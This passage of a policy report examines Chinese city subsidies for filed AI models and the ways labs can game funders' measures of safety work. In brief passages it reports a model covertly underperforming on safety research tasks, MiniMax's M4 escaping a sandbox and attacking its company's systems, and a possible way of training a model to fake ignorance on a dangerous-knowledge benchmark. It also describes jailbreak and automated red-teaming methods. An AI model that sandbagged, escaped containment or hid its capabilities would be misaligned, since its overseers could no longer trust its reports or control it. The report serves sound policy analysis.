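| Haizhu | Up to 1 million | The firm's first filing only |
| Longgang | 2 million | First ten filed industry models with "advanced" performance |
| Beijing sub-centre (draft) | Up to 1 million | The application must work well in use |
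| Zhuhai (draft) | Vouchers for up to 60% of computing costs, instead of 50% | 10 million per firm a year |

None of the six documents ties the reward to the model's score or requires the firm to spend the money on safety. A firm whose model barely passed at 90% gets the same reward as one whose model scored 99%. Zhuhai's vouchers pay for computing power, which a firm can use to make its models more capable. Filing adds most for a firm that spends about 16.7 million yuan a year on computing, which would get 10 million back instead of 8.3 million. A firm that spends more than 20 million would reach the 10 million cap without filing, so it would gain nothing by doing so.

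Fuzhou pays for each model, so a firm there could earn more by presenting one system as two. The gain would be small, because two filings and a registration already reach the 500,000 yuan cap. Chongqing and Haizhu pay only for a firm's first filing, so splitting a model would not earn a firm more, though setting up a second company might. Longgang pays only the first ten firms, which gives every applicant a reason to hurry.

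The difference between filing and registration also gives firms a reason to alter models they would otherwise use unchanged. A firm that uses someone else's model as is only has to register, and Chongqing and Haizhu pay nothing for registration. If the firm fine-tunes the model, which means training it a little further on its own data, the result counts as a new model and needs its own filing. That filing could earn the firm up to a million yuan.

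In Haizhu, a firm with a filing can also claim up to 60% of the rent for a new wholly owned subsidiary, capped at 800,000 yuan a year. Even with the easier algorithm filing, a small firm can claim half of its spending on training and optimising models, up to 1.5 million yuan a year. Haizhu requires a record free of major *anquan* accidents before it pays its rewards for growing revenue. That condition is at least based on results, although it may be meant for workplace accidents, and it doesn't apply to the filing reward.

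### Whether the rewards produced the filings

Guangdong province, which contains Haizhu, Longgang and Zhuhai, had 195 filed models by September 2026, according to Nandu Big Data Research Institute's *195款备案大模型* (2026). Eight passed in 2023, 90 in 2025 and 73 in the first nine months of 2026, which leaves 24 for 2024. Only 32 models in the whole province passed before 2025, so at least 27 of Haizhu's 59 passed after the district had started paying rewards.

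Filings also grew faster in Guangdong than in the rest of the country. China had 302 filed services at the end of 2024 (Cui, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, 2025) and 1,112 by the end of August 2026 (Yicai, *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*, 2026). Guangdong's share rose from about a tenth to about a sixth. Haizhu has far more filings than the 33 in Nanshan, the Shenzhen district where Tencent has its headquarters.

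Factors other than rewards may also have increased filings in the same period. Most of Haizhu's 59 filed models are based in its Pazhou AI zone, which might have drawn AI firms to Haizhu without any filing reward. The joint laboratory began helping firms with their filings in September 2025, and Li Qiuling (2026), in *稳居全国前列！广东已有164款备案大模型*, partly credits the province's filing service for Guangzhou's lead. Other provinces also pay rewards, so comparing Guangdong with them doesn't isolate the effect of rewards.

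Longgang's record suggests that the money does not explain where models are filed. Longgang offered twice as much as Haizhu, but it can have at most 14 of Shenzhen's 64 filed models, because Nanshan and another district, Futian, have 50. This is weak evidence if Longgang's measures never took effect, but it fits the idea that filings are concentrated where the AI industry already is.

Regulators were also enforcing the rules more strictly. *大模型备案潮涌，AI合规从选择题变成必答题* (2026), an article that promotes a law firm's services, says that the first phase of enforcement dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. It also says that unfiled services faced a cut-off on 30 June 2026 and unregistered applications on 30 September. Law firms benefit when deadlines sound frightening, but the regulator's counts are consistent with the September deadline. New registrations rose from 133 in July and August to 224 in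 September and October, while new filings rose only from 124 to 133.

If every firm obeyed the law, a reward could change only where and when firms file. A company that moves from Foshan to Haizhu for the money raises Haizhu's count but not China's. Qian suspects that some filings are "geographic arbitrage" of this kind. But 3,500 offending products suggest that many firms don't obey, some perhaps out of ignorance. The lawyers Zhu and Lü (2026) write in *企业AI备案了吗？* that companies often give too little thought to whether they may launch a service as soon as they have connected it to a model. A million yuan might persuade such a firm to file and so put its model through tests it would otherwise have skipped. The reward could reduce risk among these firms, but the published counts don't show how many there are.

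Some firms say filing changed how they work. At a publicity event for the joint laboratory, an engineer at Guangzhou Shuzhi Technology told Nandu that the process helps companies set lasting rules for model safety, data and internal procedures. Others valued the certificate because customers trust it, and one chief executive called it a badge of trust. Firms that need the certificate to win customers would probably file without a reward.

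### Agents, question banks and copies

Firms can hire agents to handle their filings, as they could for InnoCom. *森辰智算* (2026), an advertisement on a Chinese business news site, offers to write a firm's application and safety self-assessment. The agency claims more than 200 clients and a 98% pass rate for algorithm filings, the easier procedure, and accuses competitors of reusing templates. The advertisement proves only that such agents exist. Still, a self-assessment that an outsider writes from a few interviews can satisfy an official without anyone at the firm learning much about the model.

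The public laboratory in Guangdong, at least, also provides ready-made questions. Shared question banks can be useful, because a ten-person company is unlikely to write 2,000 good questions on 31 subjects, and a common bank makes results easier to compare. 数世咨询, a Chinese consultancy, found in a 2025 survey that compliance was the main reason companies bought products to protect their models, though some of the buyers may well have ended up with better safeguards.

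It is harder to tell how many filed models are near-copies of one another. About 80% of Guangdong's filed models come from small and medium-sized firms, many of which fine-tune an existing model for one industry. Thirty of the 195 are for education and research, and a single batch in July 2026 included three for emotional support and mental health. This pattern would fit firms tweaking models to collect rewards, but it would also fit firms selling specialised products. One filed model, for school canteens, comes from a company whose monitoring platform in Zhanjiang flagged seven incidents in its first two weeks, so that filing is not empty, however little the model differs from its parent. A city could check whether a service still had users a year after it paid the reward, much as the patent office could check whether an owner still paid to renew a patent.

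### Tests that nobody can read

The self-assessment goes to the regulator, and the public sees only that the firm passed. An article in China Economic Review (2026), *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, summarises a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent, released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The researchers could match a published safety result to only 31 specific models, and only nine of those had one by launch. They found no safety disclosure for 813.

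Firms with missing results may still have tested privately, and any that filed a public service had to submit test results to the regulator. The 857 releases can't be matched one for one with the 1,245 filings, because the filing system began only in 2023 and doesn't count updates separately. State-backed researchers also hold back results. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests in which a government think tank found high risks in Chinese models but mostly didn't disclose which model had which problem.

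Still, a city that pays for a filing learns only whether it passed, and outsiders have no score to check. Outside researchers who doubt a published result can repeat the test, but with a filing they don't know which questions the firm asked or how many times it tried.

Some developers have since begun to disclose more. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that in December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy on severe risks, and MiniMax described its findings from testing its M4 model. M4 had broken modern encryption schemes, escaped from a sandbox (a sealed test environment) and attacked the company's own systems. MiniMax held some capabilities back from the public version. A thousand questions about unlawful content would not have uncovered any of this, and a model with these abilities could pass the filing test with a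 high score.

### Paying the customer instead

Xiamen, a city in Fujian province, pays companies that use filed models. Under rules that took effect in October 2026, a company that develops products with a filed model can recover up to 30% of what it spends on the model and related tools, to a maximum of 2 million yuan a year. It has to spend about 6.7 million yuan to receive the maximum. The company pays the rest itself, so it has a reason to choose a model that works.

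The rules guard against several tricks that Chinese firms used in earlier programmes. The buyer and seller must be unrelated, so a firm can't sell to a company it controls, as the car maker did. A firm can't claim twice for one project by renaming it or splitting it up. Officials may inspect the site, and they publish the list of recipients before paying. Longgang offers similar support of up to 5 million yuan a year, but it requires the parties to be unrelated only for purchases of computing power, not of models.

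Two unrelated firms could still each buy 6.7 million yuan of model services from the other. The payments would cancel out, and each firm could claim 2 million yuan from the city. Officials could look for customers who are also suppliers, but a ring of three or four firms would be harder to spot.

Xiamen's rules do little to reward safety beyond the filing itself. Every filed model qualifies for the same 30%, and a company building an app will usually choose among them by price and quality. The rules also offer up to 3 million yuan for outstanding industry models. Officials score these models out of 100, with 40 points for technical level, 30 for the prospects of continued upgrading, 30 for user reviews and adoption, and none specifically for safety.

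## Which measures of AI safety work track lower risk

The filing rewards in Chinese cities pay for one certificate. A funder could instead pay for papers, benchmark scores, tests, staff, spending, published policies, repaired flaws or a low number of incidents. Each of these measures gives the funder some information about a lab's safety work, but they differ in how far a lab can improve them without reducing any risk, and in how much money or effort that takes.

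### Papers

A safety paper shows that somebody studied a problem and wrote up enough for others to use. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety and governance organisation, counts the papers on frontier safety (the risks of the most advanced models) that come out of China each month. Its *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found an average of nearly 15 a month and identified 11 key research groups. Concordia's July 2026 edition counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, and identified 28 groups, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

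That is a rise of 58% in ten months, but researchers were also writing more papers overall. Submissions to arXiv, the repository where most AI researchers post papers before peer review, roughly doubled in the two years to September 2026. Growth at that rate would have taken Concordia's count from 36 to about 48. Submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold over the same two years, according to Avasthi (2026), and at that rate the count would have reached about 76. So Chinese safety papers seem to have grown faster than science as a whole but more slowly than AI research. Two single months are weak evidence, though, because papers bunch around conference deadlines.

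Concordia doesn't pay for papers, so nobody had a reason to write one just to raise its count. A ministry that paid by the same count would create that reason just as papers have become much easier to write. Monthly arXiv submissions took eight years to double from 9,869 in September 2016, and only two more to reach 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and that volunteer moderators restrained the few people who went well above it. AI tools have removed that limit. The September 2026 submissions also produced almost 9,000 support tickets.

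Gault (2026) quotes arXiv's complaint about "thin papers of narrow scope" and researchers who split one study into several articles. Lab B also split its work this way in the imaginary city that paid for safety evaluations, but it had to write its five reports by hand. Singh (2025) argues that a paper's presentation is no longer the signal it used to be. A funding official without technical training could once take tidy graphs and a long list of references as rough evidence that somebody had done some work.

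Since October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting. Ten colleagues could post 20 papers a month with all ten names on each. A funder that capped payments per applicant would face the same problem.

AI systems now do some of the research as well as the writing. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models had done poorer work on tasks framed as safety research without disclosing it.

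A paper count also doesn't show which hazards the papers address. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five American AI companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with areas the researchers call high-stakes, such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical and financial uses. Someone who worries more about losing control of AI than about bad medical advice may think those shares are about right, and a paper count can't settle which risks matter most.

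Paying for citations instead of papers would mainly change who gets the money. Strauss and colleagues credited the universities with 3,578 generative AI papers of all kinds and the companies with 1,527, after dividing up joint work. The companies' papers had 119,845 citations and the universities' had 78,858. A funder that paid per paper would send 70% of its money to the universities, while one that paid per citation would send 60% to the companies.

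### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. It tests how a model behaves, so it should track risk more closely than a paper does. But some safety scores rise whenever a company trains a bigger model, which companies would do without a subsidy.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how common this was among the models of the time. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capabilities score based on 12 ordinary tests of ability, such as school mathematics and medical questions. The score was the weighted combination of test results that varied most from model to model, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then measured how closely the models' ranking by this score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0 means no relation and −100%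 means the reverse order. They also compared the safety rankings with a ranking by the amount of computation used to train each model.

The table gives some of their results. A higher safety score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising AI | 88.8% | 91.6% |
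| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat refusals | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's own view | −66.8% | −66.8% |
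| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

The ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated with general ability at least as strongly as those tests did with each other. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study were closely tied to capabilities or computation.

When a score correlates highly with capability, a funder who pays to raise it is likely to pay for progress that was coming anyway. The score can still matter, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods may well do less harm. The measures in the bottom rows are more promising because more capable models did worse on them, so someone had to work against the trend to improve the score. But a lab could game WMDP too. A model scores well by getting multiple-choice questions about dangerous science wrong, so the lab could train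 it to choose wrong answers while keeping the knowledge.

With only 26 models, the correlations in the middle of the table are uncertain. Chance could easily produce the −31.4% for jailbreaks even if the true correlation were zero, but the 81.2% for TruthfulQA is too strong to explain that way.

Ren and colleagues also found a case where a formula mixes safety with ability. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. If $C$ is the model's stated confidence and $p$ is how often it is right at that confidence, the score splits into two parts:

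$$\text{Brier} = \mathbb{E}\left[(p - C)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[p(1-p)\right].$$

Only the left-hand part of the Brier score measures calibration. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure. Its calibration is perfect, and it scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Another model that is right 95% of the time but always says it is 85% sure scores 0.01 + 0.0475 = 0.0575, which looks much better, although its stated confidence is wrong by ten points. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy. When Ren and colleagues used only the calibration part, the correlation fell to 20.1%.

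Benchmarks can be misused this way even when their creators warn against it. Scores on the BBQ Disambiguated question set have a 76.8% correlation with capabilities, and its creators included it only as a comparison for their real bias test. Ren and colleagues criticize Google DeepMind for reporting it as a safety result. They also say grant applications contribute to safetywashing, since researchers may describe capabilities work as safety work to please funders, but they give no data on how often that happens.

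### Whether the benchmarks agree

Later research has examined whether safety benchmarks each measure a single trait. HarmBench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, looked like one of the better benchmarks because Ren and colleagues used its requests in their jailbreak tests. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) analyzed models' answers to its individual items and found that several underlying traits predicted the answers far better than one did. A lab could therefore raise its total score by improving on the easiest of those traits.

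Results on one safety benchmark also barely predict results on another, according to work by Gringras cited in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026). Most of the variation came from particular models doing well on particular benchmarks. This makes selective reporting easy. With ten unrelated benchmarks, an exactly average lab has a 65% chance of scoring in the top tenth on at least one, and it can publish that one.

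Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that developers do not report standardised safety measures for most frontier models, according to Blockport's *US-China AI Gap Narrows; Safety Benchmarks Lag* (2026). The SemiAnalysis count of Chinese releases fits this pattern. A subsidy for publishing scores would probably lead labs to publish more of them, but the labs would still choose which ones.

A score is also hard to translate into expected harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that scoring schemes rarely specify what real-world quantity a score represents, or whether doubling it halves the risk. It surveyed about 210 benchmarks and found that 68% test single question-and-answer exchanges. Such tests can't catch a model that escapes from its sandbox over many steps, as MiniMax's M4 did.

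### China's state benchmarks

A government could stop labs from choosing their own tests by setting one for everybody. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a research centre under China's industry ministry began building a safety benchmark in July 2026 and invited companies and experts to help. The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and will combine automated stress tests with human checks. It also covers 31 risks in five categories, probably the same list as in the national standard for model filings, which also has 31 risks in five groups. The standard's list includes neither biological weapons nor loss of control.

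Companies know where models fail, so it makes sense to involve them, but they also benefit from an exam they can pass. The centre could ask companies to propose types of questions and then write the actual questions itself.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, has run its own safety benchmark since April 2024. Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reports that version 2.0 added frontier risks. In an earlier round, all fifteen models tested gave made-up answers more than 10% of the time, and the rates varied widely, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Because the rates varied, a funder could use the test to reward better performance.

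Concordia AI runs a platform that compares leading developers worldwide on cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. According to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, developers' own assessments lack standardisation and independent verification, which the platform is meant to supply. In August 2026, Concordia's *AI Safety in China* reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold. The rise came soon after a new version of the platform, so a change of method may explain part of it, and the indices cover far more than Chinese models. Still, they rose in the same year that Concordia counted many more Chinese safety papers, so the higher paper count is not evidence that risk was falling.

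### Evaluations and red-team hours

Paying per evaluation or per hour of red-teaming rewards effort. Testing can find dangerous flaws that a lab would otherwise miss, but a lab can also log hours by having testers attack a well-protected chat window or by leaving an AI agent to run old attacks overnight. It is hard to say how often this happens because, as Strauss and colleagues point out, companies don't share their internal evaluation results.

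Even when a lab tests a model honestly and finds no dangerous failures, the model may still fail many times a day in use. If a model fails dangerously in a share $p$ of conversations, the chance that $n$ random tests all miss the problem is $(1-p)^n$, which is about 5% when $p$ is $3/n$. A lab that runs 1,000 tests without a failure can therefore claim only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. For a product that handles a million conversations a day, that could still mean up to 3,000 dangerous failures a day. Lowering that limit to three a day would take a million tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble what people really ask.

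Funders should therefore care more about what a test could have found than how long it took. Having someone outside the lab design the test helps, as when DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to do this for a fee that did not depend on the results.

### Safety staff and safety spending

A funder can use the number of people who work on safety to gauge how much work a lab is able to do, but the easiest way to raise that number is to change job titles. Ren and colleagues describe a related habit in research of treating whatever a safety team publishes as safety work, even when it would otherwise pass for an ordinary capabilities paper. Company research teams have also moved closer to product teams, according to Strauss and colleagues, so a growing safety team may spend more of its time on the product.

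A funder can guard against this by paying only for people hired from outside and checking what each of them did before. The lab then has to pay an outside hire's salary to fake the measure. New hires can also be useful even if their first project fails, because they learn how to do the work.

Spending is easier to inflate than staff numbers, because a lab can relabel product work as safety work, much as InnoCom firms relabelled office costs. A lab could honestly say that training its model to give answers people prefer is safety spending. But MT-Bench, which measures those preferences, mostly measures capability, so the same money would also make the model more capable.

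### Published safety policies

A safety policy says what a developer will test for and what it will do if a test goes badly. It can reduce risk by committing the developer to a decision before there is a launch date to protect. But a developer can also write ten pages of good intentions, and AI tools have made those as easy to produce as papers. Strauss and colleagues found that companies' risk disclosures deal almost entirely with malicious users and leave out harm from the companies' own commercial choices.

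Paying for the document alone would therefore buy very little. A funder could instead ask whether a policy has ever changed a release. MiniMax, for instance, withheld some of M4's capabilities from the public and probably lost some customers as a result. A company that writes a policy only to collect a subsidy would be unlikely to accept such a loss.

### Vulnerabilities found and fixed

A vulnerability is a specific way to make a system misbehave, such as a jailbreak. Fixing one changes the system itself, so the number fixed is more closely tied to risk than any measure discussed so far. But the count is easy to inflate. Ren and colleagues tested models with 1,405 human-written jailbreak templates, and HarmBench contains 410 kinds of harmful behaviour. Pairing every template with every behaviour would give 576,050 prompts, so a lab with a single weakness in its refusals could claim to have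 found and fixed thousands of vulnerabilities.

A lab could also block only the exact prompt in the report. Ren and colleagues used an attack in which one AI model keeps rewording a request until the target model complies, and blocking one wording won't stop that for long. A funder could run such an attack before and after the fix, with the same number of attempts each time, and pay the lab according to how much the success rate falls. This would cost more than counting reports, but the lab would have to fix the underlying weakness to get paid.

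The number of vulnerabilities that remain matters most, and two teams working separately can provide a rough estimate of it. Suppose one team finds 30 flaws, the other finds 20, and 10 appear on both lists. The first team found half of the flaws on the second team's list, which suggests it found about half of all the flaws, or 30 out of about 60. Together the teams found 40 different flaws, so about 20 remain undiscovered. This estimate is usually too low because both teams tend to find the same easy flaws.

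### Incidents

Incident counts are the measure closest to risk because they record harms and near misses that have happened. But the easiest way for a company to lower its count is to stop reporting. Strauss and colleagues note that companies hold the detailed incident records and have financial reasons to play down problems. Outsiders rely on patchy public databases. Paying companies for having fewer incidents would reward them for not reporting, and paying for each report would bring in many trivial ones.

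Some incidents reach the public record without the company reporting them. Strauss and colleagues mention lawsuits over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, and nearly 30 copyright cases against AI developers. People who sue a developer have no reason to protect its subsidy. But lawsuits come late, and they cover only harms that a victim can trace to a company.

When serious incidents are rare, the yearly count can also fall sharply by chance. A lab that averages ten a year will have five or fewer in about 7% of years by luck alone. If a scheme rewarded labs for halving their incidents, about two of 30 such labs would collect the reward in a given year without having changed anything.

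### The case for counting

Counting still has advantages. It costs the funder little, anyone can check the total, and officials can't easily bend it to favour a friend. The officials who ran InnoCom followed their rules and took no bribes, probably partly because the rules were clear. Expert judgement is more open to pressure, and a ministry that could decide freely what counts as safety might fund work on the national image.

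Counting papers could also help a young field. The number of Chinese researcher groups that Concordia identified grew from 11 to 28 in about two years, and *The State of AI Safety in China* had already reported in 2024 that the quality of the work was rising along with its volume. EconoTimes reports that Nick Corvino, in an essay for ChinaTalk, described independent safety researchers in China as having "basically no money". A small flat payment for each paper would reach researchers without ministry contacts. Avasthi adds that a person with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days, and that this is still real science because people choose the questions and judge the answers.

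These are good arguments for paying small sums for things expensive to produce. China's patent refunds seem to have done little harm while they stayed below the cost of a filing. But a paper that an AI system writes in an afternoon costs almost nothing, so any payment large enough to help an honest researcher would also reward a dishonest one. Nobody was paying by Concordia's count during the growth it recorded, so that growth can't show what such a payment would do.

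The table ranks the eight measures by a judgement of the evidence above, and neighbouring ranks are close. Incidents rank first for closeness to risk but only sixth for how hard they are to fake, so a funder could use them only if somebody other than the lab kept the record.

| Measure | Closeness to risk (1 = closest) | Cost of faking (1 = highest) | Cheapest way to fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1 | 6 | Stop reporting them |
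| Vulnerabilities found and fixed | 2 | 1 | Split one weakness into many reports |
| Evaluations or red-team hours | 3 | 3 | Run easy tests for longer |
| Benchmark scores | 4 | 4 | Train a bigger model and publish the best score |
| Safety staff | 5 | 2 | Change job titles |
| Safety spending | 6 | 5 | Relabel product work |
| Papers | 7 | 7 | Slice one study, or let AI write it |
| Published safety policies | 8 | 8 | Write a vague document |

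## Whether the money adds safety work or replaces the firm's own

A subsidy can add little safety work if the firm cuts its own safety spending in response, even when the funder measures the right thing and nobody games it. Suppose a laboratory plans to spend $100 million on safety. It then receives a $30 million grant and spends $110 million, of which $80 million is its own money. The grant has added $10 million of safety work and freed $20 million for other uses, which may include making models more capable.

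In money terms, the additional share of a subsidy is

$$\frac{S_1 - S_0}{G},$$

where $S_1$ is what the lab spends on safety with the subsidy, $S_0$ is what it would have spent without it, and $G$ is the subsidy. Here the share is (110 − 100)/30, or one third. Economists say that the grant has "crowded out" the rest. The share can also exceed one, if a grant persuades a lab to start a project and put in money of its own.

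The lab may have spent the whole grant on the project it described and kept accurate accounts. An auditor can check the $110 million the lab spent but not the $100 million, which was only a plan.

### What grants do to ordinary research budgets

Hardly any evidence exists on safety grants, so the nearest guide is research on subsidies for business R&D. *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies* combines 52 company-level studies published since 2000. It rejects the idea that subsidies crowd out private research, but finds no sign that firms add much of their own money. On average, a $30 million grant would therefore raise research spending by about $30 million. But estimates vary a lot, and according to *Information asymmetry, risk aversion and R&D subsidies*, about 40–45% of published ones show either crowding out or no extra private spending.

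Company size may explain some of the variation. Sancho-Bosch and Huergo (2025), in *When More Is Not Better*, studied Spanish manufacturers that received research subsidies between 2008 and 2018. Among firms with 500 or more staff, those with larger subsidies spent less of their own money on research. Sancho-Bosch and Huergo suggest that very large firms set their research budgets years ahead, whether or not they receive a grant.

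Smaller firms' own research spending rose with the subsidy up to a point and then fell. It peaked at a subsidy of about €7,000 for firms with fewer than 50 staff and €28,000 for those with 250 to 499. The average subsidies were €59,000 and €250,000, so most firms were well past the peak. Their total research spending may still have grown, since their own spending can fall by less than the subsidy rises.

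Some of the fall in firms' own spending may be an accounting effect. A firm that records a three-year grant in a single year will seem to have spent little of its own money that year, and the error grows with the size of the grant. Sancho-Bosch and Huergo allowed for cases where own spending came out negative, but a grant equal to most of a year's budget would still make own spending look too low.

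### When a subsidy displaces someone else's work

Subsidised safety work can also replace work at another company. Tsoy modelled a supply chain in which one provider sells access to an AI model and several competing firms use it, as travel agencies might use a chatbot. The model runs in four steps:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. It negotiates an access fee with each firm.
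3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add.
4. The firms compete for customers.

Only the firms pay when the chatbot makes a mistake, through lost reputation or penalties. If a firm adds $k$ units of training and the provider has done $n$, mistakes raise the firm's cost per unit of output by

$$\frac{b}{(k + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}.$$

Here $b$ is how costly mistakes are and $\beta$ is how quickly training reduces them. The exponent $\rho$ is below one because the provider's general training suits each firm's needs less well than the firm's own. A firm keeps buying training until another unit costs more than it saves, which gives it a target for the total:

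$$k_m = \left(\frac{\beta b A}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of a unit of training and $A$ is how much the firm's profit falls when its costs rise. The firm then fills the gap between the target and whatever the provider has contributed.

Firms pay for some safety without state help. The provider has less reason to, because it gains only through higher fees and has to share that gain with the firms when they negotiate.

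Suppose the safety target is 100 units and the provider contributes 30, so each firm adds 70. If a subsidy raises the provider's contribution to 50, each firm cuts its own training to 50. The provider has done real work and the firms have saved money, but the total is still 100, so their customers are no safer. The subsidy raises the total only if it pushes the provider's contribution above 100. The subsidy may still be worth paying, since the provider does once what every firm would otherwise repeat.

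Paying the firms works better. Suppose $\beta = 1$, the provider contributes nothing, and training costs $1 a unit. If the state covers half the price, the target rises from 100 units to 141. The state pays $71 and the firm's own spending falls from $100 to $71, so about 58% of the subsidy pays for extra training and the rest replaces money the firm would have spent anyway.

The formula contains $b$ and $\lambda$ only as a ratio, so doubling what a mistake costs the firm raises its target by as much as halving the price of training. The regulator can therefore get the same safety from fines, which companies pay, or from subsidies, which taxpayers pay. The table compares these options with others that Tsoy considers.

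| Measure | Effect on total safety training | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy to the firms | Rises if the firms do any training of their own | Taxpayers |
| Subsidy to the provider | Rises only if the provider's contribution passes the firms' target | Taxpayers, though a tax on the industry could recover part |
| Higher fines for mistakes | Rises | The companies |
| Minimum standard for the firms | Rises if the standard is above what they would reach anyway | The firms, which may stop using AI if it is too strict |
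| Minimum standard for the provider | Rises only if the required contribution passes the firms' target | The provider, which may leave the market |
| Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider | None | The firms, through higher fees |

Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce the rules perfectly and that safety training is always real, which rules out box-ticking. The model also leaves out catastrophes and assumes that extra safety training never makes the product less useful.

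### When the released money makes models more capable

Tsoy's companies cannot spend their savings on a more powerful model. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied a race in which they can. Each lab buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Performance is $p = BX_p^{\beta}$, where $X_p$ is the computing power spent on it, and safety is

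$$s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}.$$

The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ give the returns to computing power, and $A$ and $B$ are constants. These letters are unrelated to Tsoy's. The important parameter is $\theta$. When it is above zero, a more capable model is harder to make safe. A lab's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance, and its chance of avoiding a disaster is $s/(1+s)$. A disaster harms every lab, whichever one caused it.

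If computing power gets cheaper and a lab doubles both kinds of spending, its safety changes by a factor of $2^{\alpha - \theta\beta}$, which is below one if $\theta > \alpha/\beta$. Jensen and colleagues found that the same threshold applies when two identical labs respond to each other. Cheaper computing lowers safety if $\theta$ is above $\alpha/\beta$ and raises it if $\theta$ is below. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$ and $\theta = 1.5$, doubling cuts $s$ by 16%, so a lab with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster would drop to 77%.

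The same formula gives a rough estimate of the grant's effect at the lab that added $10 million and released $20 million. The estimate treats the money as computing power, keeps the same exponents, and assumes the lab's performance spending rose from $400 million to $420 million. Under these assumptions, $s$ rises by about 1%. If the whole $30 million had gone to extra safety work, $s$ would have risen by 14%. If the lab had been spending less than about $300 million on performance, the grant would have made its models less safe.

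Jensen and colleagues also model a government that favours one lab. A modest discount can reduce safety, because the favoured lab speeds up and its rival cuts corners to keep pace. But as the favoured lab's price approaches zero, the chance of avoiding disaster approaches certainty, because its rival can no longer compete and the lab can be careful without losing the race. This result holds only if the prize for winning is fixed. If a lab wants stronger AI for its own sake, it may go on racing alone. A government would also have to give one company something close to a monopoly on advanced AI, which has dangers the model does not include.

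Subsidising the more careful lab is not always better than subsidising its rival. It helps if the rival thinks safety is almost trivial and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. But if one lab is more careful because it fears a disaster more, subsidising its rival is often better, because the careful lab will not compromise much under pressure, while the rival has less reason to rush once it is ahead. The earlier calculation, which found that choosing a lab that cares about safety mattered more than the bonus rate, considered a lab with no competitor.

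Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer for many combinations of values and did not prove the results. They also did not estimate $\theta$, so the model can't show whether cheaper computing would help or harm today. It does show that a computing voucher a lab can spend on anything, like the ones Zhuhai proposed, could help or harm depending on $\theta$.

### Spillovers against liability, insurance and rules

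The main argument for public money is that safety work has spillovers and large upfront costs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for faster investment to keep pace with commercially driven growth in capabilities. Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. Fewer respondents chose "much more" when the survey's examples of such research included biased decisions, and Trout infers that catastrophic risks are the neglected part. The experts may be right that safety research needs more priority, but their answers don't show that spillovers cause the shortage or that the state should pay.

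Many people would rather make AI companies pay for their own safety work. A company that has to compensate the people it harms has a reason to fund that work, and the taxpayer pays nothing. This arrangement is fairer, and it also suits ordinary product failures, which customers already punish. Trout notes that a firm that stopped its chatbots from inventing facts would gain a large advantage over its competitors.

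Liability is weaker against catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the owners can lose only the company, so their expected loss is $500 million. Liability therefore gives them a tenth of the incentive they should have to prevent the harm.

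Liability also does little about spillovers. If a piece of research costs $10 million and would save each of five labs $6 million in expected claims, it is worth $30 million to the industry, but no lab will pay for it alone.

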